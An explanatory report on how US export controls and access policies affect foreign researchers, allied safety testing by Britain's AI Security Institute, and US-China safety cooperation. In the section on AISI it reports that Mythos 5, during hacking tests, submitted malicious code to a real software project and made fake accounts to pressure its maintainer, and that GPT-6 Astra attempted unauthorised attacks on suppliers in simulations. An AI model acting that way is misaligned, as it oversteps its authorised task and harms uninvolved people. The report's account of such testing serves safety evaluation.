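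The lab needs a separate rule for foreign travel. If the student or her American professor takes a laptop with the weights on it to a conference in Shanghai, that is an ordinary export to China, whatever the traveler's citizenship.

A written plan does not prove that the lab follows it. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general's office, found that BIS relied partly on companies' internal controls but had no programme for assessing whether they worked. BIS has closer contact with some universities through an outreach programme, which had assigned an enforcement agent to each of 29 research universities by the end of fiscal year 2023.

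### If one researcher needs a licence

Suppose the lab does need the chip documentation, and 3E001 covers it for national security reasons alone. The postdoc may qualify for the licence exception for nationals of group B countries, which include India. The student does not, so the university needs a licence before it shows her the documents.

When BIS imposed new controls on advanced chips and chip-making technology in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports, including the release of that technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. According to Scott, officials concluded that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would illegally pass on the technology. Public comments generally supported the exemption, and BIS kept it. Older controls on electronics technology still apply, so the university has to find out which control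 covers the documents.

If the student needs a licence, the university applies for it, because it would be releasing the documents to her. Each application covers one person. It includes her résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that she will pass the technology on, and it explains what technology she would receive and why she needs it. BIS can make the safeguards in the technology control plan a condition of the licence.

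A BIS officer checks that the application is complete, the names are right, the control number fits the technology and the stated use is plausible. The officer also checks whether the recipient is allowed to have the technology and considers any advice from enforcement staff. BIS consults the Defense, Energy and State departments where they have a role, and a senior officer approves the decision. Until the licence arrives, the university must keep the student away from the documents. In the meantime she can work on the weights, which need no licence, or on a model that anyone can download.

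### How long a licence takes and how often BIS refuses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. That average covers roughly 30,500 applications of all kinds. It was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal year 2023. BIS points out that 62 days is well below the 90-day statutory benchmark and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

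In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the current leadership for the delays and cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. The 2024 average suggests that most of the slowdown came earlier. But the 2025 average covers only applications BIS processed that year, so it would leave out any that BIS was still holding.

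The student's application would probably take longer than average. Shepardson reported for Reuters that applications involving China took about 77 days in fiscal year 2022, compared with about 40 for all countries. Most of these applications were not about employees. For employee applications, Lin's *US chipmakers lament slowing license approvals process for hiring Chinese nationals* summarised a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that US chip makers were waiting six to eight months for approvals that had usually taken a few weeks.

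Delays in deemed-export licences have continued. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35 percent of surveyed companies cited them. The sample was small, and the council represents companies that do business with China, but the companies' complaint fits the official averages.

Outright refusals are much rarer than long waits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), BIS denied three of 482 licence applications to release technology to Chinese nationals in 2020, or about 0.6 percent. This low rate probably makes an applicant's chances look better than they are, because BIS can also return an application without approving or denying it. In fiscal year 2023, it approved 85 percent of all applications, returned 13 percent and denied 2 percent. Employers may also not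 apply for people they expect BIS to reject.

In fiscal year 2022, BIS approved 69.9 percent of all applications for exports to China, including goods, and denied or returned the rest. The student's chances are probably better, because that figure includes sales to Chinese companies with links to the military.

The public figures on deemed exports are old. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website listed separate statistics only up to 2022. The agency's totals for 2023 and 2025 combine releases to foreign staff with shipments of goods, so they do not show what share of deemed-export licences now concerns Chinese nationals. None of the figures shows how BIS would treat an application to share a frontier model's weights. A lab that needs a licence for a Chinese student should plan for a wait of several months and have other work ready for the student.

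### Universities during the June 2026 shutdown

There appears to be no public record of what universities did when Anthropic turned off its two models. Universities had little to decide about their foreign staff, because American researchers lost access too. A lab that was using Fable 5 in an experiment would have had to wait until July 1 or repeat the work with another model, because switching models midway can make earlier results hard to compare with later ones.

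If the lab in the worked case had held a copy of the weights when a similar letter arrived, Anthropic could not have turned off that copy as it could the models on its own servers. The university would have had to decide within hours whether the letter applied to it. It would probably have had to block the student and the postdoc, even though neither had needed a licence the day before, while their American colleagues carried on. A lab that accepts unpublished weights should therefore be able to close individual accounts quickly. It should also test its methods on an openly available model so that its foreign members can continue their research.

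## How have the restrictions affected safety testing by allied governments?

Government safety institutes usually cannot switch to an open model when they lose access to a closed one, as university labs often can, because their job is to find out what a particular new model can do. American companies make most of the leading closed models, so foreign institutes depend on those companies for access and, since June 2026, on the US government as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get access to one major Anthropic model before the model's release in September. In October the White House reportedly dropped its objection to British testing.

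### Why testers need a model before its release

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Narayan (2026), speaking in London as Britain's AI minister, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it now has more than a hundred technical experts. Companies let AISI test their models voluntarily, and it cannot require them to do so.

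Before a release, a developer can still strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch. Afterwards, testers can open an ordinary account, but they see the model with its safeguards on, which matters most for hacking and biology. On Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, the cybersecurity scores come from Mythos because Fable's extra safeguards interfere with such tasks. Nobody can simply buy a Mythos account, and a Fable account would show a tester how often the model refuses, but not what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

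Institutes without access to the models have to work from documents. A centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a technical report describing the company's own tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says it aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, not to evaluate the models. Such a review can show that a company left something out, but not that a reported score is wrong.

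Early access also has limits. An AISI official told GovInsider, in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, that some risks appear only once companies and government agencies are using a system.

### What AISI found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. AISI tested it and published the results the same month.

The first set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

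Each challenge tests a separate skill, whereas a real attack links many steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

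AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The testers had told the model to attack and given it network access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

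The results became part of a longer series of measurements. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Such a series is much less useful if it leaves out the most capable models.

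The British government also uses such knowledge to warn others. On April 15, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

### What the June order did to testers and defenders

The June 12 letter also covered foreign governments, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI keep testing Fable 5. In practice, nobody outside the company could use the model after the shutdown.

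The order also affected organisations that use these models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Shortly before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Any foreign member using Mythos 5 lost access on June 12. The order did not name the older Mythos Preview.

Access to Mythos 5 returned first to what Anthropic describes as "a set of US organizations". For a few days, a British engineer at one of them could therefore use the model, while British government testers, as far as the public record shows, could not.

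In a House of Lords debate that month, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said it had been known for a while that access to US models "might be restricted", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The restrictions also unsettled the wider group of safety institutes. Several governments, including Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed a network of these institutes in 2024 to work together on testing. After a meeting in Seoul, Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, told the news service MLex that delegates wanted access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) also reported Kim's concern that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the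 leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

This is one official's account of a private meeting, so it does not show how many institutes shared the complaint. The delegates asked only for warning, not for a veto. The obvious body to ask was their American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AISI's own interruption was probably short. In July it found that models in its hacking tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. AISI's later investigation (AISI, 2026) described the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted and that it had since tightened its security and monitoring.

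The incident could be used to argue for or against foreign testing. AISI failed to contain a dangerous model, which might make an American official hesitate to share the next one. But Anthropic found similar failures in tests of its own models, so the problem was not limited to foreign testers. AISI also discovered and published behaviour that matters to anyone who uses the model. No official has publicly cited the incident as a reason for withholding later models.

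### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given AISI access before the launch, although it had given access to comparable US organisations. The newspaper called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the reports of concern inside the government and AISI to people familiar with the matter.

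The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI continued to work closely with partners, "including Anthropic", and that only the week before it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of release. The spokesperson said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

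AISI's lack of access to the model is well established. Anthropic described the model in its announcement as available only to a set of US organisations, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic's reason for not giving AISI access is not established. The company did not answer IT Pro's questions and declined to comment to Politico. It said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to reach "a broader set of domestic and international partners". This suggests that officials had some say in who received the model, but not that they told Anthropic to leave out AISI.

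On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. According to Stan, the official explained, "Because they're American companies", and called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model".

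If the official was right, the policy already applied to Mythos 5.1, and government pressure is the most likely explanation. But the official spoke anonymously, more than three weeks after the release. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic released the model on September 1, so an instruction that kept it out of pre-release testing must have come earlier.

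AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, which also seems to contradict the official's account. Both may be true, though, because the reported request was to wait for an American test, and OpenAI may have completed one in time. Neither the company nor the government has published the dates needed to check this.

The request came to light two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get these models for testing, but could not confirm this with either company.

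A rule that the US tests first could shut allies out of pre-release testing even if nobody intends it to. If the American review takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows before release, AISI receives the model on launch day at the earliest. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued on X that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the rule would delay the tester with more capacity.

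The June order depended on citizenship, but the September request applied to an institution and so would have excluded even an American scientist on AISI's staff in London.

### Access since October

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. According to Butcher, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

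It is less clear whether the September request covered Google. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic in its account. The Telegraph also mentioned Google DeepMind, but that may mean only that AISI could now expect models from all three companies. Including Google would have been odd, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The European Union waited longer for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on September 10 after months of talks. By then the model was three months old and Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. There appears to be no later public report that ENISA received it.

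The table shows what is known about AISI's access to each model and where the information comes from.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested it and published results that month | AISI |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Tested the safeguards before release | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Had tested it by July | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | None before release | Financial Times; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
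| GPT-6 Astra | September | Tested it before release | British government |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly none before release | Press reports; a British official confirmed the White House request |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | No public record | None |

AISI used its access to GPT-6 Astra to test the model in simulations, where the model attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI published the evaluation on September 28.

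Mythos 5.2 was the first Mythos model after the reported reversal. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that its system card includes a report by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the model through Anthropic's verification programmes, and Anthropic describes the users as vetted organisations, no longer as American ones. These terms are better for cyber defenders abroad than the September terms for Mythos 5.1, but approved customers still get the model only after its release.

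### What the unpublished US framework may say about allies

Allied safety institutes would be natural candidates for the "trusted partners" who receive a model early under the June executive order, but outsiders do not know whether the framework lets developers share models with foreign governments. Conner still considered this an open question on October 13, two days after the Telegraph's report.

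The little information made public concerns other matters. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the administration's pre-release review covers only closed models, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. Foreign institutes can therefore still test any open-weight model, including Chinese ones, once its developer publishes it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If trusted partners are chosen this way, an ally's access depends on what officials decide for each model.

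### A passing disruption or a lasting change

Some evidence suggests that the trouble arose because the US government was still writing its rules. The June controls lasted 18 days. AISI was testing American models again by July, and the White House reportedly withdrew the September request less than three weeks after the press revealed it. The request's stated purpose was to test first, which would still allow sharing later. Anthropic also said it wanted to add international partners.

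Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank in London, expects the opposite. In September he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested on X that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. His comment does not represent US policy, but it shows how access could be used in bargaining.

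McBride's prediction of steady decline looks too strong after October. His account of how Washington sees access has more support, because the official who defended the September request cited the companies' nationality, and Britain recovered its access by lobbying, not through any published rule or agreement. The interruptions were short, but they can still hinder testing. Anthropic released three generations of Mythos between June and November, so a delay of two or three months can leave testers studying a model the company has already replaced.

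Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Britain could require companies to have a model tested before selling it there. That would give AISI some leverage over products such as Fable, but very little over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If British law required a company to hand over a model and Washington asked it not to, the company might launch the model later in Britain.

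## What safety research can Americans and Chinese still do together?

Americans and Chinese can still work together on models, code and papers that anyone can obtain, which covers a good deal of safety research. Researchers in mainland China have no authorised way to use the leading American models, whereas Britain's safety institute lacked access to some American models for only a few weeks or months. Since October 2026, China has also regulated what its own companies and scientists may send abroad.

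### What a researcher in China can reach

The main barrier to using American closed models is the companies' own policy. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, whatever the user's nationality.

Researchers in both countries can download models with published weights, and many of the best of these are Chinese. A team split between Boston and Beijing can therefore study how the same model works inside, remove its safeguards to see what it would do without them, and check each other's results.

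A team split between the US and China cannot test the strongest models together. Suppose a US company reports that a new training method made its closed model less likely to deceive users. An academic in Boston can test the model for deception through an account. Her co-author in Beijing can only try the method on an open model. If it fails there, the company's claim may still be right, because a weaker model may not deceive in the same way. The Boston author could run the team's prompts and publish the answers for anyone, including her colleague, to read. She would have to check the company's terms first, and she could not pass on an answer that contained controlled technology.

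Americans have wider access to Chinese models, including closed ones, because Chinese companies sell remote access abroad. Either government could restrict this access. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). In 2025, US officials considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration had still not decided how to handle Chinese open models.

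| Research task | Researcher in mainland China | Researcher in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Study the internals of a published model | Yes | Yes |
| Question a closed American model | No, under the companies' terms | Yes, once the company sells access |
| Question a closed Chinese model | Yes, if the company sells access | Yes, if the company sells access abroad |
| Work with unpublished American weights | Only if the company agrees; some recipients and uses need a US licence | Only if the company agrees |
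| Work with unpublished weights of the largest Chinese models | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees and registers the transfer in China |

### Joint papers and conferences

US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American authors, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. The paper's figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show how the newer restrictions have affected collaboration.

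US export law does not restrict most joint writing on AI safety by Americans and Chinese, but the planned National Science Foundation ban would rule out some projects whose Chinese authors work for restricted organisations.

In March 2026, US sanctions law caused a dispute over NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. A US foundation runs the conference, and the handbook for authors said that NeurIPS could not provide services such as peer review to institutions under US sanctions. It linked to a government search tool that covers many Chinese companies and universities. Chinese scientific bodies protested, and the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would stop funding travel to the conference. NeurIPS then said it had pointed to a broader list than the law required, and narrowed the rule to the Treasury's main list of blocked persons, which includes few AI research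 institutions.

The correction came before the submission deadline, so the rule probably excluded few Chinese authors. The Chinese response may have hurt them more if it took away their travel money. The episode also shows how a conference can go further than the law requires by relying on a search tool that combines lists with different legal effects.

### Scientific dialogues and official talks

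Senior Chinese and Western scientists meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to agree on joint statements. The meetings began in Britain in 2023 and later moved to Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who works in Beijing. The statements call for limits on dangerous behaviour, such as a model copying itself without permission, and for ways to check that developers respect those limits. The statements are not binding, and the meetings do not give participants access to each other's models.

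The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 resembles a research plan. More than 100 contributors, including researchers from China and the United States, sorted safety problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also looked for areas where competing companies and countries would all benefit from sharing results. A scientist in either country can take a problem from the list and publish on it without anyone's permission, though the document provides no funding or computing power.

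Governments have done less than scientists. The two presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the presidents agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the United States did not.

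Contact resumed in 2026, and AsiaOne reported that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI. Such a channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, such as a model that has escaped from a test and is attacking foreign computers. It could also create demand for joint technical work, because officials need to agree on what counts as an incident and what to report, but it gives scientists in China no new way to examine American models.

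### Which topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research two rival states could do together without harming themselves. They look for four dangers in any proposed project:

- The work could push forward the most advanced AI capabilities in the world, including harmful ones.
- It could help the rival catch up, even if it did not advance the frontier.
- It could expose sensitive information about strategic technology.
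- It could give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Some safety methods are risky to share because they could help a rival or expose dangerous knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model less likely to say harmful things and also makes it a much better product. A rival who learned to do this well would gain both benefits. Testing whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons could expose dangerous knowledge, because a good test reflects what weapons experts know, including which steps are hard.

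The researchers conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be the best areas for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system without having to trust the person who makes it. A protocol sets out how to run a test or report an accident, for example, and two laboratories can follow the same one without exchanging models.

A method for checking how much computation a training run used illustrates the criteria. Two governments might agree to tell each other before training a model above a certain size, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Scientists from both countries could design a system in which the chips record a summary of their work and an inspector recomputes a random sample of it. Counting computation does not make a model more capable, so the project would hardly advance the frontier, and what a rival learned from it would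 be of little use in building better models. The scientists could develop the method on a small open model with ordinary chips, so they would not need anyone's secrets.

The remaining danger is that Chinese engineers could hide a backdoor in a program they wrote for American data centres, or American engineers in one for Chinese data centres. The two sides can avoid this by publishing the design together and each writing its own version. Using the method on a real training run would be more delicate than inventing it, since an inspection could reveal how many chips a company has and when it uses them. Governments would need to settle that problem by agreement, but scientists can do useful work before they do.

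During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped the two governments reach arms control agreements. In the early 1960s the United States also shared the basic design of devices that stop anyone setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues note that it could do this because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI safety technique that works on any model and can be explained in a short paper is more like those devices than like a weapons test.

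The analysis considers the risks of cooperating on each topic but not how much the work would improve safety, so a topic could meet all the criteria and still not matter much. Its contributors all gave affiliations outside China, and one of the organisations involved, the Safe AI Forum, convenes the International Dialogues. Chinese officials may have a different list of topics they consider safe to share, and China's October announcement gives some idea of what it would include.

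### What China's Announcement No. 48 requires

China bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

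The announcement's additions to the catalogue are a draft, on which the public could comment until November 15, but its registration requirement is already compulsory. From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before sending any of the listed technologies abroad, including in deals that had begun but were not complete. No final catalogue appeared to be public in early December, so the export limits were still proposals.

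An exporter has to register when it transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licenses technology held in China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other situations by notice. On the form, the exporter states who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what it is worth. The announcement requires exporters to inform the government but does not describe an approval they must wait for. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

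The ministry put the technical thresholds in an annex. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, lists the main ones. "Core data" and "important data" in the table are categories in Chinese data law for information relevant to national security.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models that offer a service after training on China's core data | Ban | Any size |
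| Large models that offer a service after training on important data | Restriction | Any size |
| Core technology of large models | Restriction | At least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | High performance |
| Planning technology for agents | Restriction | Splits a task into 20 or more steps with at least 80 percent accuracy, and completes at least 90 percent of them |

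Meeting any one of the three conditions for large models is enough. The computing threshold is the same as in the abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule. Unlike the other two, the ranking condition could start or stop applying to a company without any change to its model.

Rong reports that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below that threshold, with 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten. The proposal excludes technology already in the public domain, so it would have little effect on models whose developers have published the weights. ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would not be exempt.

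### How the Chinese rules would affect joint research

The ministry's spokesperson explained the exceptions in an interview published by the state broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A developer doesn't need an export licence to let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, a website or an app. Open releases and joint research that uses resources abroad would get automatic licences almost as soon as the company applied. Installing a restricted model on someone else's servers overseas would need an ordinary licence.

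Suppose a Chinese company wants American safety researchers to examine an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The company can give them an account without registering. If it licenses them to run the weights in California, it has to register now, and would need a licence once the catalogue takes effect, perhaps an automatic one if the work counts as joint research. Under US law, the researchers export nothing by receiving the weights, but they would by sending an improved version back to China. That export would usually need no US licence unless the company were on the Entity List or the work had a military use.

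The rules are less clear for unfinished papers. The Chinese draft excludes only technology that has already entered the public domain through publication, whereas the US rules also exempt manuscripts intended for publication. If a Chinese author emails a co-author in Boston an unpublished account of how a restricted model was trained, the email does not obviously require registration. But the spokesperson's general test was whether restricted technology leaves China, which can happen by email.

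By that test, a foreign colleague in a Beijing laboratory may see the technology without it counting as an export. The proposed catalogue has no obvious equivalent of the deemed-export rule, though a separate 2020 law does cover supplying military and dual-use items to foreign people and organisations.

China's draft rules would limit security research most tightly. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, and would restrict AI tools that find flaws in software. The Chinese spokesperson said criminals or other hostile groups could use such technology against infrastructure, and that AI must always remain under human control. American officials gave a similar reason for restricting Claude Fable 5 in June. Because both governments fear this misuse, measuring it has become one of the hardest kinds of research to do together.

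### Limits on Chinese staff and companies

China also restricts researchers' travel, though its measures are harder to document. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would disclose secrets, or that the US would detain them and use them in negotiations. The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Neither report rests on a published rule, and practice may have changed since. If such limits still apply, they would keep company researchers from attending meetings in the United States even when the organisers and US visa officers would admit them.

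The Chinese government acted more openly in the case of Manus, which made a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. That December the US company Meta agreed to buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. The government prohibited the purchase in April, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over.

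Rong describes the new catalogue and a July regulation on overseas investment as a pair. The regulation controls the people and shares of Chinese AI companies, while the catalogue lists the technologies the state considers too important to lose. A researcher who leaves a Chinese company for a safety post in London does not export a listed technology merely by moving, but anyone planning such a move after the Manus case would have reason to be careful.

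### The argument about contact

Supporters of contact argue that an accident with advanced AI would cross borders. The scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue compared the danger to nuclear war and wrote, "Humanity again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe". The Chinese ministry's spokesperson also called on countries to work together on the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it.

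Opponents doubt that a Chinese partner can be independent of the state. At the Paris summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that partnering with authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance was speaking mainly about technology infrastructure, but Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee made the case about scientists more directly in their June 2026 letter, arguing that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services.

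Supporters and critics of research cooperation can both cite Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models. Researchers around the world adopted it. The laboratory's first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company, 01.AI. American and Chinese developers both benefited, and whether the arrangement was worthwhile depends on whether one considers the total gain or the gap between the two countries.

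The objection about intelligence services is strong when an American partner would hand over something secret. It is much weaker when a project uses only published weights and ends in a public paper, since a Chinese agency could read the paper anyway. An American who helps a Chinese colleague find a flaw in a monitoring method makes that method better for everyone who uses it. The objection becomes stronger as work moves closer to the most capable closed models, where scientists would also learn the most from joint testing.

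*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, contrasts a Chinese system based on the technology and its use with an American one that sorts countries by sensitivity or political bloc. The criticism is partly fair. The AI Diffusion Rule did sort countries into groups, and the US deemed-export rule still looks at a person's citizenship, while the Chinese draft names no country for stricter treatment. But the draft does favour some countries, because it promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a body that China proposed in 2025. An American university would therefore have a weaker claim to that help than one in a member state.

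## How much security do the restrictions buy?

US officials justify restrictions on foreign researchers by citing the risk that some will pass American AI technology to a rival state, willingly or under pressure. A few known cases match that concern. But the largest documented operations used smuggled chips and fraudulent customer accounts, and a rule about researchers' citizenship has little effect on either.

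### The case for a rule by nationality

A frontier model may cost billions of dollars to develop, but the weights of one with 2 trillion parameters take up roughly two to four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worried about spies taking weights and "key algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs behind the most advanced systems. Such a secret may be short enough to explain in a conversation. An insider could therefore hand over years of a company's work in a day, and imprisoning the insider would not undo the loss. That is a reason to keep risky people away from the material instead of relying on prosecution.

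The harm from a theft also depends on its timing. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article written after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, cites estimates that China was 7 to 10 months behind. It describes unreleased models as the main danger. One stolen model could wipe out a lead of that size.

Supporters also argue that even a loyal researcher can be a security risk, because their home government can put pressure on them. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and neither article exempts citizens abroad. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco may also have parents in Wuhan whose jobs and freedom depend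 on the Chinese state. Pressure through relatives does happen. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official return from New Jersey, in which the organisers flew his elderly father to the United States to persuade him. That case did not involve technology, but the same method could work on an engineer.

Finally, a nationality rule is simple to apply, because the employer checks a document and does not have to judge anyone's character or investigate their finances. It is also harder to cheat than an interview, because a foreign intelligence service can coach a recruit but can't easily get him an American passport.

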